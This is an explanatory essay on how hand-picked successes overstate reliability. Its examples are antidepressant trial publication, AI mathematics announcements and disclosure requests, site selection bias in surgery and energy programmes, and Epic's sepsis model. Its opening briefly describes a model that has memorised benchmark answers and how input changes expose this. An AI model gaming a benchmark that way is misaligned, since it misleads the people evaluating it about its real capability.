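Simple changes to the input can test an explanation of a model's success. Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for the sum of 23 and 34. If it is adding the numbers, its answer should change when one of them changes and stay the same when the question is reworded. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything gets the original question right but fails the first test. The same method can reveal that a model has memorised the answers to a benchmark, because such a model will do badly on new problems of the same kind.

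This account of capability favors showcases in one way, because a model has to succeed reliably only under some conditions. Failures caused by a poor prompt or a broken tool do not count against it. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, depended heavily on the conditions. Buntz (2026), in *Research & Development World*, reported that the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and came close to full marks with a specially built adapter. OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9%. If the near-perfect result is sound, the model has the ability the benchmark measures, but the 62.7% is more relevant to someone who plans to use it without special preparation.

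A single picked success cannot show that a model succeeds reliably. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the probability of success is above a chosen threshold, a requirement meant to exclude "lucky guesses".

One success rules out luck better on some tasks than on others. A model can easily guess the right answer to a yes-or-no question, but random text will practically never form a valid ten-page proof, so one such proof is excellent evidence that the model has some relevant skill. The same model might still fail on the next 999 problems of similar difficulty, so the proof shows only that its success rate on such problems is above zero.

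### When one success is enough to act on

With dangerous capabilities, a single success may be all that matters. Someone who wants to break into a computer network may need to succeed only once and may be able to try many times. A method that works 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. A safety team that has seen one verified success therefore has good reason to take precautions before anyone has measured the success rate.

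Repeated failures are much weaker evidence that a system can't do something. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* points out that after 128 attempts without a success, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 2.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, 400 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Developers who publish a handful of failed attacks as evidence of safety make the same mistake as readers who treat a handful of successes as evidence of reliability.

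The argument about dangerous capabilities is a good reason for caution, but it does not support a claim about how often a system succeeds. It also assumes that failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker. If every failed break-in risks setting off an alarm, an attacker may get three tries instead of 1,000, and a method that works 0.1% of the time would have a 0.3% chance of success. A team deciding how much to spend on defences still needs to know the success rate and how many tries an attacker would get. The argument does not apply to a buyer of the support agent, because one good answer does not make up for many bad ones.

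### First successes as early signs

Another defence of showcases is that AI systems often go on to do routinely what they first did only once. For example, anyone who dismissed the first few solved problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 as lucky exceptions would have badly underestimated later systems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version.

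OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48 in Tier 4, which might raise doubts about its models' early successes. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, including five of the withheld ones. That is a quarter of the problems OpenAI had not seen and about a tenth of those it had, the opposite of what one would expect if access had helped.

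Forecasts of AI progress also give some support to this defence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts, which many readers had dismissed as hype, were also too low. He had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

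Forecasters did better over a shorter period. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the main FrontierMath set was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of computer-security skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. These results weaken the claim that almost everyone gets AI progress wrong, but the notable errors were underestimates.

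Someone who sees a first success can therefore reasonably expect higher success rates later, but the timing is much harder to predict. Scores on Tier 4 rose from about 5% to nearly full marks in 14 months, while Tesla took more than eight years to get from its self-driving video to carrying passengers with an empty driver's seat. Someone deciding what to research or regulate can act on the expectation that success rates will rise, but a company that wants to install a support agent next month needs to know the current rate.

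Both kinds of evidence are also limited. Todd scored forecasts, not showcases, so his results don't measure how often a publicised first success becomes routine. People remember FrontierMath as an example partly because models went on to solve it. A fairer test would take every showcase that AI companies published in one year, such as 2023, and check how many of those tasks current systems perform reliably for ordinary users. Epoch AI could measure the rise on Tier 4 because it had chosen the problems in advance and counted failures as well as successes.

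## Which attempts are reported: drug trials and AI mathematics

Outsiders can seldom check the second premise, that the vendor did not pick the result from many attempts. Drug trials are an exception, because a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. Researchers can therefore compare the results the company published with those it submitted.

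### Antidepressants in the journals and in the regulator's files

In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues made this comparison for 12 antidepressants in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The FDA's files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Companies send the agency the plan for each trial before it starts, so they can't hide a trial from it or later change which outcome counts as the main one.

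The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the main outcome. Companies published all but one of these, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. The other 36 trials had negative or questionable results. Turner's team found that 22 of them never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive, and only 3 appeared as failures. A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 apparently positive trials out of 51 (94%), although the FDA had judged only 38 of 74 (51%) positive.

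Withholding trials accounts for only about half of that gap. If companies had reported the same 51 trials accurately, 37 of them, or 73%, would have looked positive. Presenting failures as successes raised the figure to 94%. Even a reader who knew how many trials were missing would have been too optimistic, because nearly a quarter of the "positive" articles described trials that the FDA had not judged positive.

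The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than they were. Effect size here is the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation of the patients' scores. It averaged 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, which is the source of the 32% inflation that *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* cites. The drugs did work, since each of the 12 beat placebo when Turner's team combined all of that drug's trials.

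Some of the missing trials turned up later in "pooled" articles, which combine several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 32 of the 74 trials had no article of their own, and that 23 of those appeared only in pooled articles. 5% of the pooled articles reached a negative conclusion, and those conclusions all concerned the drug's safety, not whether it worked. Pooling also let one trial appear many times. Two trials of the drug duloxetine appeared in 44 and 36 publications. An AI vendor can get a similar effect by telling one customer's story in a video, a blog post and a conference talk, so that a casual reader counts three successes.

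Reports can also omit attempts from within a single trial. According to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, published analyses of antidepressants mostly left out patients who dropped out, some of them because the drug was not helping. The analyses that companies had to send to regulators included these patients. The invented company with the support agent would do the same as the published analyses if it averaged the savings of customers who still used the agent after a year and ignored those who had cancelled.

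### What trial registration changed

Medicine's main remedy is registration. Researchers enter a trial in a public register before it begins, so that anyone can later ask what happened to it. The US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 a group of leading medical editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance. The next year, registrations rose by 73% in five months. A US law of 2007 made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results.

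*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The published record had become more accurate but was still too favourable.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive according to the FDA | 51% | 50% |
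| Apparently positive in print | 94% | 71% |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Inflation | 32% | 21% |

The 71% comes from applying the 2008 method to the newer trials. Of the 24 that were published, 17 looked positive. Companies openly reported 7 of the 15 failed trials (47%), compared with 11% of the failed trials of older drugs (by a slightly different count from the one in 2008). Six of the other eight were never published, and two appeared only in a pooled article, which handled dropouts differently and found a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues combined those two trials using the method the FDA relied on, the benefit was not statistically significant.

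Individual drugs varied widely around these averages. The FDA had seven trials of vilazodone. Journals had published only the two positive ones, and the other five had failed. The drug's effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's files. By contrast, the makers of the two newest drugs published every trial, including five that failed.

Registration may have helped more trials reach publication. Of the 30 trials listed in the 2022 study, all 22 with a registration number reached a journal in some form, while six of the eight without one never did. This is only suggestive, because the unregistered trials were probably older on the whole, and companies' habits were changing for other reasons too. Turner and colleagues mention lawsuits and the publicity that antidepressants in particular had attracted.

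The inflation disappeared in a narrower calculation that used only the doses the FDA had unambiguously approved. That is reassuring for a patient taking one of those doses, but it is weaker evidence that reporting has become honest. The FDA approves the doses that did well, so the narrower calculation leaves out many of the results that a company would want to hide.

Registration makes it possible to see that a trial's results are missing, but someone still has to enforce reporting. When Turner and colleagues wrote, US authorities had failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines for unreported results, and many journals still published trials that researchers had registered late or not at all. Turner and colleagues prefer a stricter system, Registered Reports, in which a journal decides whether to publish a study before anyone has seen the results. More than 300 journals offered it by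 2021, but few major medical journals did.

### AI and the Erdős problems

No regulator keeps a record of every problem that AI companies have given their models. Outsiders learn about the failures only from the companies or from people who run their own tests.

Hiding enough failed trials can make a useless drug look useful. In mathematics, hiding failed attempts distorts only claims about the success rate, because a correct proof is still correct however many other attempts failed. Tao lists four facts that readers would need to estimate that rate and that developers often leave out: the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing power used, and how much of the answer was already in the literature.

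In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that catalogues these problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". When his site lists a problem as open, it means only that he does not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

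Mark Sellke, who had run the search with Mehtaab Sawhney, had described it more carefully than Weil. He wrote that they had used thousands of GPT-5 queries and that the ten problems were "listed as open". Weil left out the number of queries and changed "listed as open" to "unsolved". The search was useful because solutions can go unnoticed for years in papers that use different terms from the original question. It was evidence that GPT-5 was good at searching the literature, but not that it could prove anything new.

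By January 2026 models were solving some of these problems themselves. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, the first solution that Tao confirmed as an AI system's own dates from 4 January. Neel Somani then used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281, in number theory. Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. He accepted that earlier proofs might have influenced the model, but found its proof "rather different" from them.

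Two mathematicians, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, also built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. The success rate was 1% to 2%, with the successes concentrated among the easier problems. At that rate, someone who tried 600 problems could expect 6 to 12 solutions, each of which would make a true and impressive announcement.

The next success was on a much more important problem. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946. It concerns the maximum number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only very slightly faster than *n*, but the model's proof showed that some arrangements exceed that rate. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published that August, lists five later papers that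 build on the disproof, and Bloom is an author of one.

The disproof was plainly new mathematics, which answered Tao's question about the literature. The number of attempts was less clear. OpenAI wrote that it had discovered the disproof "while evaluating an unreleased model", so the model was probably working on other problems too. A reader could conclude that the model was capable of an important original result, but couldn't tell how often it produced one.

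### Ten results and a Millennium problem

In August OpenAI published ten more results, all from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. They included a proof that a certain kind of infinite group exists, which had been a central open question in group theory; new limits on how densely spheres can fill space in high dimensions; and a result about a problem on grids of points that matters for cryptography. For each, OpenAI released a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

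OpenAI disclosed more this time. It said that the model had produced the mathematical arguments, that people had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its public prices. It also released the model's account of how it reached each solution. But it described the ten as "a selection" and did not mention the failures. Willison (2026), in a blog post that shares OpenAI's title, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew on how many problems it had spent $2,000 without finding a solution.

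OpenAI's sentence reads as though the ten problems cost $2,000 in total, but Willison took $2,000 to be the cost of each, which would make the total $20,000. Either way, the figure covers only the successes.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a far more famous result. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a reward of $1 million. OpenAI also said that it had set the model to work on "all open Millennium Prize problems and a few other high-impact problems". Six of the seven were open at the time, so readers could work out that the model had solved one of six, though not how it had done on the "few other" problems. One in six is a remarkable record on problems this difficult, and OpenAI's description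 of what it tried is much more informative than "a selection of ten".

The announcement also started a dispute over credit, which *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the problem for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, heavily and made a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after news of their work had reached the company. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. He says OpenAI did not answer that question, but told him that the model did not look up user data.

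OpenAI and Buckmaster agree on the order of events. OpenAI wrote that on 1 September it heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been resolved, and that these rumours, along with a jump in the model's performance, inspired its effort. The rumours matter for predicting the next success, because hearing that a famous problem has just become solvable is a reason to spend millions of dollars on computing for it, and most open problems come with no such tip. The model's own contribution would be smaller if it also had access to the drafts, but the public evidence does not show whether it did.

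OpenAI released its first success rate for the new model with the same announcement. Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a report in the Chinese business press, describes a chart on which the model solved up to nearly 48% of a selected set of open problems, almost three times the best result for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, on 21 September, that the model had resolved "more than 100 long-standing open problems". The claim turned out to be true, but readers could not check even that the successes existed until OpenAI published the proofs in October.

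### What mathematicians asked AI developers to disclose

OpenAI had by then approached several leading mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead formed an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, and they accept no payment. The group asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies.

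AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) followed on 29 September. Much of it concerns human understanding. The group worries that companies will publish proofs that nobody can explain, not even the people who wrote the prompts, and it wants the companies to pay for the work of understanding the proofs. It also asks companies to search the literature and cite earlier papers with the same ideas, even if the model produced those ideas independently.

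Several of the requests cover the facts on Tao's list. For each result, AGMAI asks for the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks the company to explain how it came to use AI on that particular problem. A company that releases many results together should add a document explaining how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" the model tried and failed to solve.

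The phrase "of comparable difficulty" matters because a company could otherwise combine its results on easy and impossible problems and report an accurate total that told readers little. AGMAI also asked companies to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models" altogether.

### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

A week later OpenAI published 722 papers, sorted into 372 results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. This was the first large collection of AI successes in mathematics to come with the number of problems attempted.

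The 372 publications equal 9.3% of the 4,000 problems attempted, but the model fully solved a smaller share. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls them "new mathematical results". Scientific American, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), explains that they either resolve an open problem or make substantial progress on one. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems attempted, and 8.4% if special cases are included.

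This distinction is easy to lose. Leech and colleagues themselves later say the model claimed to solve 372 of 4,000 problems. Anyone quoting the release should say either that about 9% of the attempts gave a publishable result or that about 6% gave a complete solution.

Both figures are far below the 48% on OpenAI's chart in September (Leech and colleagues put the earlier rate at 45%). The two announcements are compatible, because the chart showed the model's highest score on a selected set of problems, perhaps with more computing power for each, while the October total covered a much longer list. But someone who took 48% as the chance that the model would solve an open problem would have overestimated its full solutions on the October list by a factor of eight. A percentage can mislead as badly as a success story if readers don't know what list the problems came from.

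The October total also raises the apparent cost of each result. OpenAI put the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If the failed attempts took as long, the total was about 32 hours per result and about 51 per full solution. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours costs between $100 and $1,000, so a full solution would cost between about $1,700 and $17,000, including the failures. That is still cheap for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve, but it is 17 times the cost implied by the three-hour average for published results.

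According to the Scientific American passage, OpenAI said that almost all of the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt, but Leech and colleagues point out that the most celebrated one did not come from the standard procedure. That result shows that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out, and mathematicians could previously rule them out only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region in question. A reader therefore can't infer from the average that three hours of computing would produce a result like this.

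The results are real despite this arithmetic. A computer has checked the zeta function proof, and the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who had done the same would get "an instant Fields Medal". The release also included a solution of the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Leech and colleagues counted 90 problems from one AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which barely affects the total. Few mathematicians settle a handful of long-standing problems in a career, so a success rate of 6% on a list like this is extraordinary.

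Progress was also very fast. In January, AI systems were solving 1% to 2% of Erdős problems, mostly the easier ones. Nine months later, one model was fully solving about 6% of a list that included some of the most famous problems in the subject. These rates come from different lists, so their ratio does not measure the improvement and probably understates it. The September chart is better evidence because it compared two models on the same problems. Even a selection of problems that makes AI look good can support such a comparison, if OpenAI chose them before it knew which ones the newer model would solve.

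### Which requests OpenAI followed

OpenAI said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice for the October release. It followed some requests in full, others in part and one not at all.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| The number of failures on comparable problems, and how the company chose the problems | Published statistics on the number of problems attempted, about 4,000 in total |
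| Prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Published both for ten results |
| The estimated cost of each result | Gave estimates of the computing used, with an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Computer-checkable proofs as far as possible | Published complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results and promised more |
| A repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring community-hosted ones |
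| Money to help people understand the results, with non-profit institutions deciding who gets it | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |
| An end to testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined |

The total of 4,000 was the most useful item for judging the model's success rate, but it does not show how hard the other 3,600 or so problems were. The model is much better than 6% suggests if most of them were as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, and worse if many were minor questions that few people had ever tried. Similarly, the ten published prompts show how much help the model had on only those ten problems, and OpenAI chose which ten to publish.

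OpenAI defended its refusal to stop by arguing that it was important to "continue to evaluate our internal frontier models on mathematics and other sciences". It said this would speed up the development of tools for those fields, and that it was working to release the model responsibly.

This is a reasonable defence of testing. A company has to find out what a model can do before deciding whether and how to release it, and open problems are a good test because the answers can't have leaked. AGMAI's objection also rests largely on the value of human understanding, which is separate from whether a showcase is representative. But closed models make selection harder to detect. Ivanisvili and Mars Seven could track success rates in January because the problems were on a public website and anyone could pay to use the models. Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for the internal model in October,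 so everyone had to rely on the company's own count.

OpenAI could keep testing its internal models and still make that count much easier to trust. If it named every problem it had tried, mathematicians could judge how hard the failures were, and other companies could run their own models on the same list. Better still, it could commit to the list before starting, as drug companies do when they register a trial. Publishing the list in advance might set off a race to solve the problems first, which the quarrel with Buckmaster suggests is a real risk. OpenAI could avoid this by publishing only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the list that does not reveal what is on it. When OpenAI later released the list with its results, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the company had not removed any failures.

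## Which sites are chosen: medical trials, energy programmes and hospital software

The third premise is that the sites where a product was tried resemble the target population. If the product works better or worse at those sites than elsewhere, the results suffer from site selection bias. They could then mislead a buyer even if the vendor satisfied the second premise by publishing every attempt, including failures.

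This bias is hard to notice because it can arise without anyone hiding or misreporting anything. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) points out that a trial at several sites gives an unbiased estimate for those sites no matter how they came to take part, because researchers assign the treatment at random after the sites join. The error comes from applying that estimate to other sites.

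### Surgeons in the carotid trials

In a carotid endarterectomy, a surgeon opens one of the main arteries in the neck and removes the fatty deposits that narrow it. The operation can prevent strokes but can also cause them, so its value depends heavily on the surgeon.

A large trial called ACAS accepted only surgeons with a good safety record, initially rejected 40% of applicants, and barred surgeons whose patients did badly during the trial (Rothwell 2005, *External validity of randomised controlled trials*). The operation lowered patients' risk of a stroke over five years by about 5 percentage points. Rothwell attributes this benefit largely to the low risk of the operation in the trial, and compares that risk with the risks other surgeons published in the next five years.

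| Outcome of the operation | In ACAS | In other surgeons' published results |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.14% (1 of 724 patients) | 1.11% |
| Stroke or death | 1.50% (11 of 724 patients) | 4.30% |

The eightfold difference in deaths is imprecise because ACAS had only one death. The threefold difference in strokes and deaths is firmer because it rests on more cases, and because Rothwell used only studies in which a neurologist had checked the patients, as in ACAS. All else being equal, the additional 2.8 points of risk would cancel more than half of the 5-point benefit. Ordinary surgeons may have done even worse, since surgeons with poor results have little reason to publish them.

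ACAS had a good reason to screen its surgeons, and Rothwell agrees that trials should exclude centres that cannot treat patients safely. But the surgeons ACAS rejected probably went on operating. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, reports that the use of carotid surgery nearly doubled after two large trials in the 1990s found it effective. A study of administrative records then found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs.

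Results can vary between sites even when the surgeons are equally good. In the European Carotid Surgery Trial, the typical British patient entered the trial more than two months after their last symptoms, compared with about three weeks in Belgium and the Netherlands. Surgery prevents the most strokes when it is done soon after warning symptoms. Among patients with severely narrowed arteries, surgery lowered the five-year risk of a stroke on the affected side by 19.9 percentage points at centres with short delays and 7.6 points at centres with long ones. According to Rothwell, none of the trial's publications mentioned this difference.

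Some trials also select patients by how well they respond. One trial of tacrine, an Alzheimer's drug, first gave 632 patients a six-week course that included several doses of the drug. Only the 215 who measurably improved on it entered the main comparison with a placebo. The company with the support agent would do much the same if it ran short pilots with many customers and then measured savings only at those whose pilots went well.

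### Opower's 111 trials

The carotid results compare trials with whatever other surgeons published. Allcott could measure site selection bias much better, because one company had run the same programme as a randomised trial in more than a hundred places.

The company Opower wrote two-page letters that American electricity suppliers sent to their customers. Each letter compared the household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in similar-sized houses, and gave tips on using less. By February 2013, 58 suppliers had run 111 trials covering 8.6 million households.

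Every one of these trials was internally sound, with a randomly chosen control group. Customers generally didn't know they were being studied, and in the average programme only about 0.6% of recipients opted out in the first year. The letters were also nearly the same everywhere, unlike job training, for example, which can vary from town to town.

Allcott had detailed records for the first ten sites, which included about 508,000 households. The letters reduced electricity use there by 1.7% on average. Allcott used these records to predict the average saving at the next 101 sites, with two standard methods of adjusting for differences between the households. One assumed that savings rise or fall in a straight line with characteristics such as house size. The other gave more weight to early households that resembled the later ones.

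| | Average saving at the next 101 sites |
|---|---|
| Predicted, straight-line method | 1.92% |
| Predicted, weighting method | 1.67% |
| Actual | 1.26% |

The predictions were too high by 0.66 and 0.41 percentage points, or about 52% and 33% of the actual saving. In a nationwide programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $920 million and $560 million.

The adjustments did not help. The straight-line method made the prediction worse, mainly because more of the later homes had electric heating, and such homes had saved more at the first ten sites. When Allcott predicted each later site separately, the predictions did not correlate with the results. A vendor's customer stories usually give readers far less evidence than ten large trials across the country.

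Allcott considered several reasons why the early sites might differ from the later ones, and they did not all push in the same direction.

| Mechanism | Who took part | How much they saved | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Suppliers often sent letters to heavy users first | Heavy users saved more | Early results too high |
| Income and environmentalism | Suppliers in richer and greener areas were more likely to join, and to join early | Their customers saved more | Early results too high |
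| Ownership | For-profit suppliers mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked | Their customers saved less | Early results too high, but later ones too low once for-profit suppliers were over-represented |
| Size | Large suppliers were more likely to join | Their customers probably saved less, perhaps because people in cities are less likely to know their neighbours | Results too low |
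| Other energy-saving programmes | Suppliers that already had such programmes may have been more likely to join | The letters could work better alongside them, or have less left to save | Unclear |

Only the first of these involved deliberately choosing people who would respond well. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 suppliers, starting with personal contacts, and worked with the ten that agreed. Neither the founders nor the suppliers had much idea where the letters would work best. An AI company that signs up whoever is keen could get equally unrepresentative results.

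Known differences between suppliers explained slightly less than a third of the decline in savings from earlier to later sites. Even all 111 trials together were not representative of the country. Applying their average saving nationwide gives first-year savings of $1.80 billion, but adjusting for the known differences reduces this to $1.45 billion. Allcott warns that unmeasured differences may bias even the lower figure.

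Still, trial results borrowed from other sites were more accurate than estimates made without a randomised control group, for example by comparing electricity use before and after the letters arrived. Randomisation separated the effect of the letters from everything else that was happening at the trial sites.

### How large the bias can be

In 2013 Robert Olsen and three colleagues published a formula for the size of this bias. Let B be the effect of a product at a site and P the site's chance of inclusion in the sample. Write E[B] for the average of B across the target population. A site with twice the chance of inclusion counts twice as much in the sample on average, so the average effect that the sample will show is:

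E[PB] / E[P]

The bias is the difference between this and the true average, E[B]:

bias = (E[PB] − E[P]E[B]) / E[P]

The top of this fraction is the covariance of P and B, which measures how strongly they rise and fall together. A covariance equals the correlation r between two quantities multiplied by both of their standard deviations, so:

bias = r × σ_B × (σ_P / E[P])

The bias equals the correlation between a site's chance of inclusion and its effect, multiplied by the spread of effects across sites and by the relative spread of the inclusion chances. Andrews and Oster (2017) apply the same idea to individuals in *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*. They write the bias as a covariance between people's treatment effects and the weights that would make the sample match the population.

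The World Bank's *External validity as seen from other quantitative social sciences* points out that there is no bias if any of the three factors is zero. A product that works equally well everywhere can therefore be tested anywhere. A lottery among all sites also removes the bias, because every site has the same chance of being chosen. So does choosing sites in a way unrelated to the effect.

Suppose the support agent raises the 400 customers' resolution rates by an average of 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose also that the correlation between a customer's gain and its chance of appearing in a success story is 0.4, and that the standard deviation of those chances is twice their mean. The bias is then 0.4 × 10 × 2 = 8 points, so the average gain in the stories will be 18 points instead of 10.

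Such numbers could easily arise if the marketing team considers only the 80 customers it knows well and draws eight of them at random. Each of the 80 then has a 10% chance of inclusion and the other 320 have none, so the average chance is 2%, the standard deviation is 4 percentage points, and the relative spread is 2. A correlation of 0.4 means that the 80 familiar customers gain 18 points on average and the others 8. The stories therefore show nearly double the true average gain, even though nobody looked for the best results.

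Publishing more stories from the same group would not help. If the team wrote about all 80 familiar customers, the average would still be 18 points, but readers would have ten times as many cases and would probably be much more confident in the wrong number.

If the company hand-picks eight customers, each of them has a 100% chance of inclusion and the other 392 have none. The relative spread is then 7, and a correlation of only 0.1 produces a bias of 7 points. A small correlation was also enough to produce a bias at Opower. Savings at its 111 sites had a standard deviation of 0.45 points, and treating the first ten sites as the sample gives a relative spread of about 3.2. The gap between the average saving at those ten sites and at all 111 implies a correlation of roughly 0.25.

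A buyer rarely knows any of the formula's three factors. A vendor could often estimate the spread of effects from its own records, but the correlation depends on results at sites that nobody has measured. The formula is therefore better for judging whether a suspected bias could be large than for correcting a published figure.

### Epic's sepsis model

Hospital software is a good place to look for the same problem in AI, because hospitals keep detailed records and some publish tests of what they have bought. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records to many US hospitals, also offers models that use those records to make predictions. One model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

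Researchers usually evaluate such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model, based on three sites.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where it scored 0.63. At the alert level they studied, it caught a third of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined this study with two later ones and found an average score of 0.65, with results from 0.54 to 0.72. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction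 Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a wider range for outside tests, from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83. None of the hospitals Patel and colleagues covered reached the range Epic had reported, though at least one outside test elsewhere did.

The choice of sites is only one possible reason. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, although doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. Researchers have also questioned whether Epic's definition of sepsis matched the one doctors use. Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, so a model may learn habits peculiar to those hospitals. Software may therefore have been fitted to the hospital that tests it, which is a different problem from holding a surgical trial at a hospital with an unusually good surgeon.

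Patel and colleagues made the same comparison for other Epic models.

| What the model predicts | Score reported by Epic | Average score in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Over more than 540,000 hospital stays, the deterioration model did almost exactly as well as Epic had reported. For the end-of-life care model, part of the gap between Epic's figure and the outside results comes from the patients tested. Two of the three outside studies included only people with cancer, and it is hard to rank people by risk when all of them are seriously ill. In the third study, of about 216,000 people aged 65 or over, the model scored 0.82, much closer to Epic's figure but still below it.

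Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, and the results are much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new model scored 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. It beat the old version at all four, and at Emory and MetroHealth it scored above the range of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from three sites.

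These figures are for a model that each health system had first tuned on its own past patients, so they may not hold at a hospital that skips this step. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a routine blood test was available, because Epic recommends ignoring the model's scores for them. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

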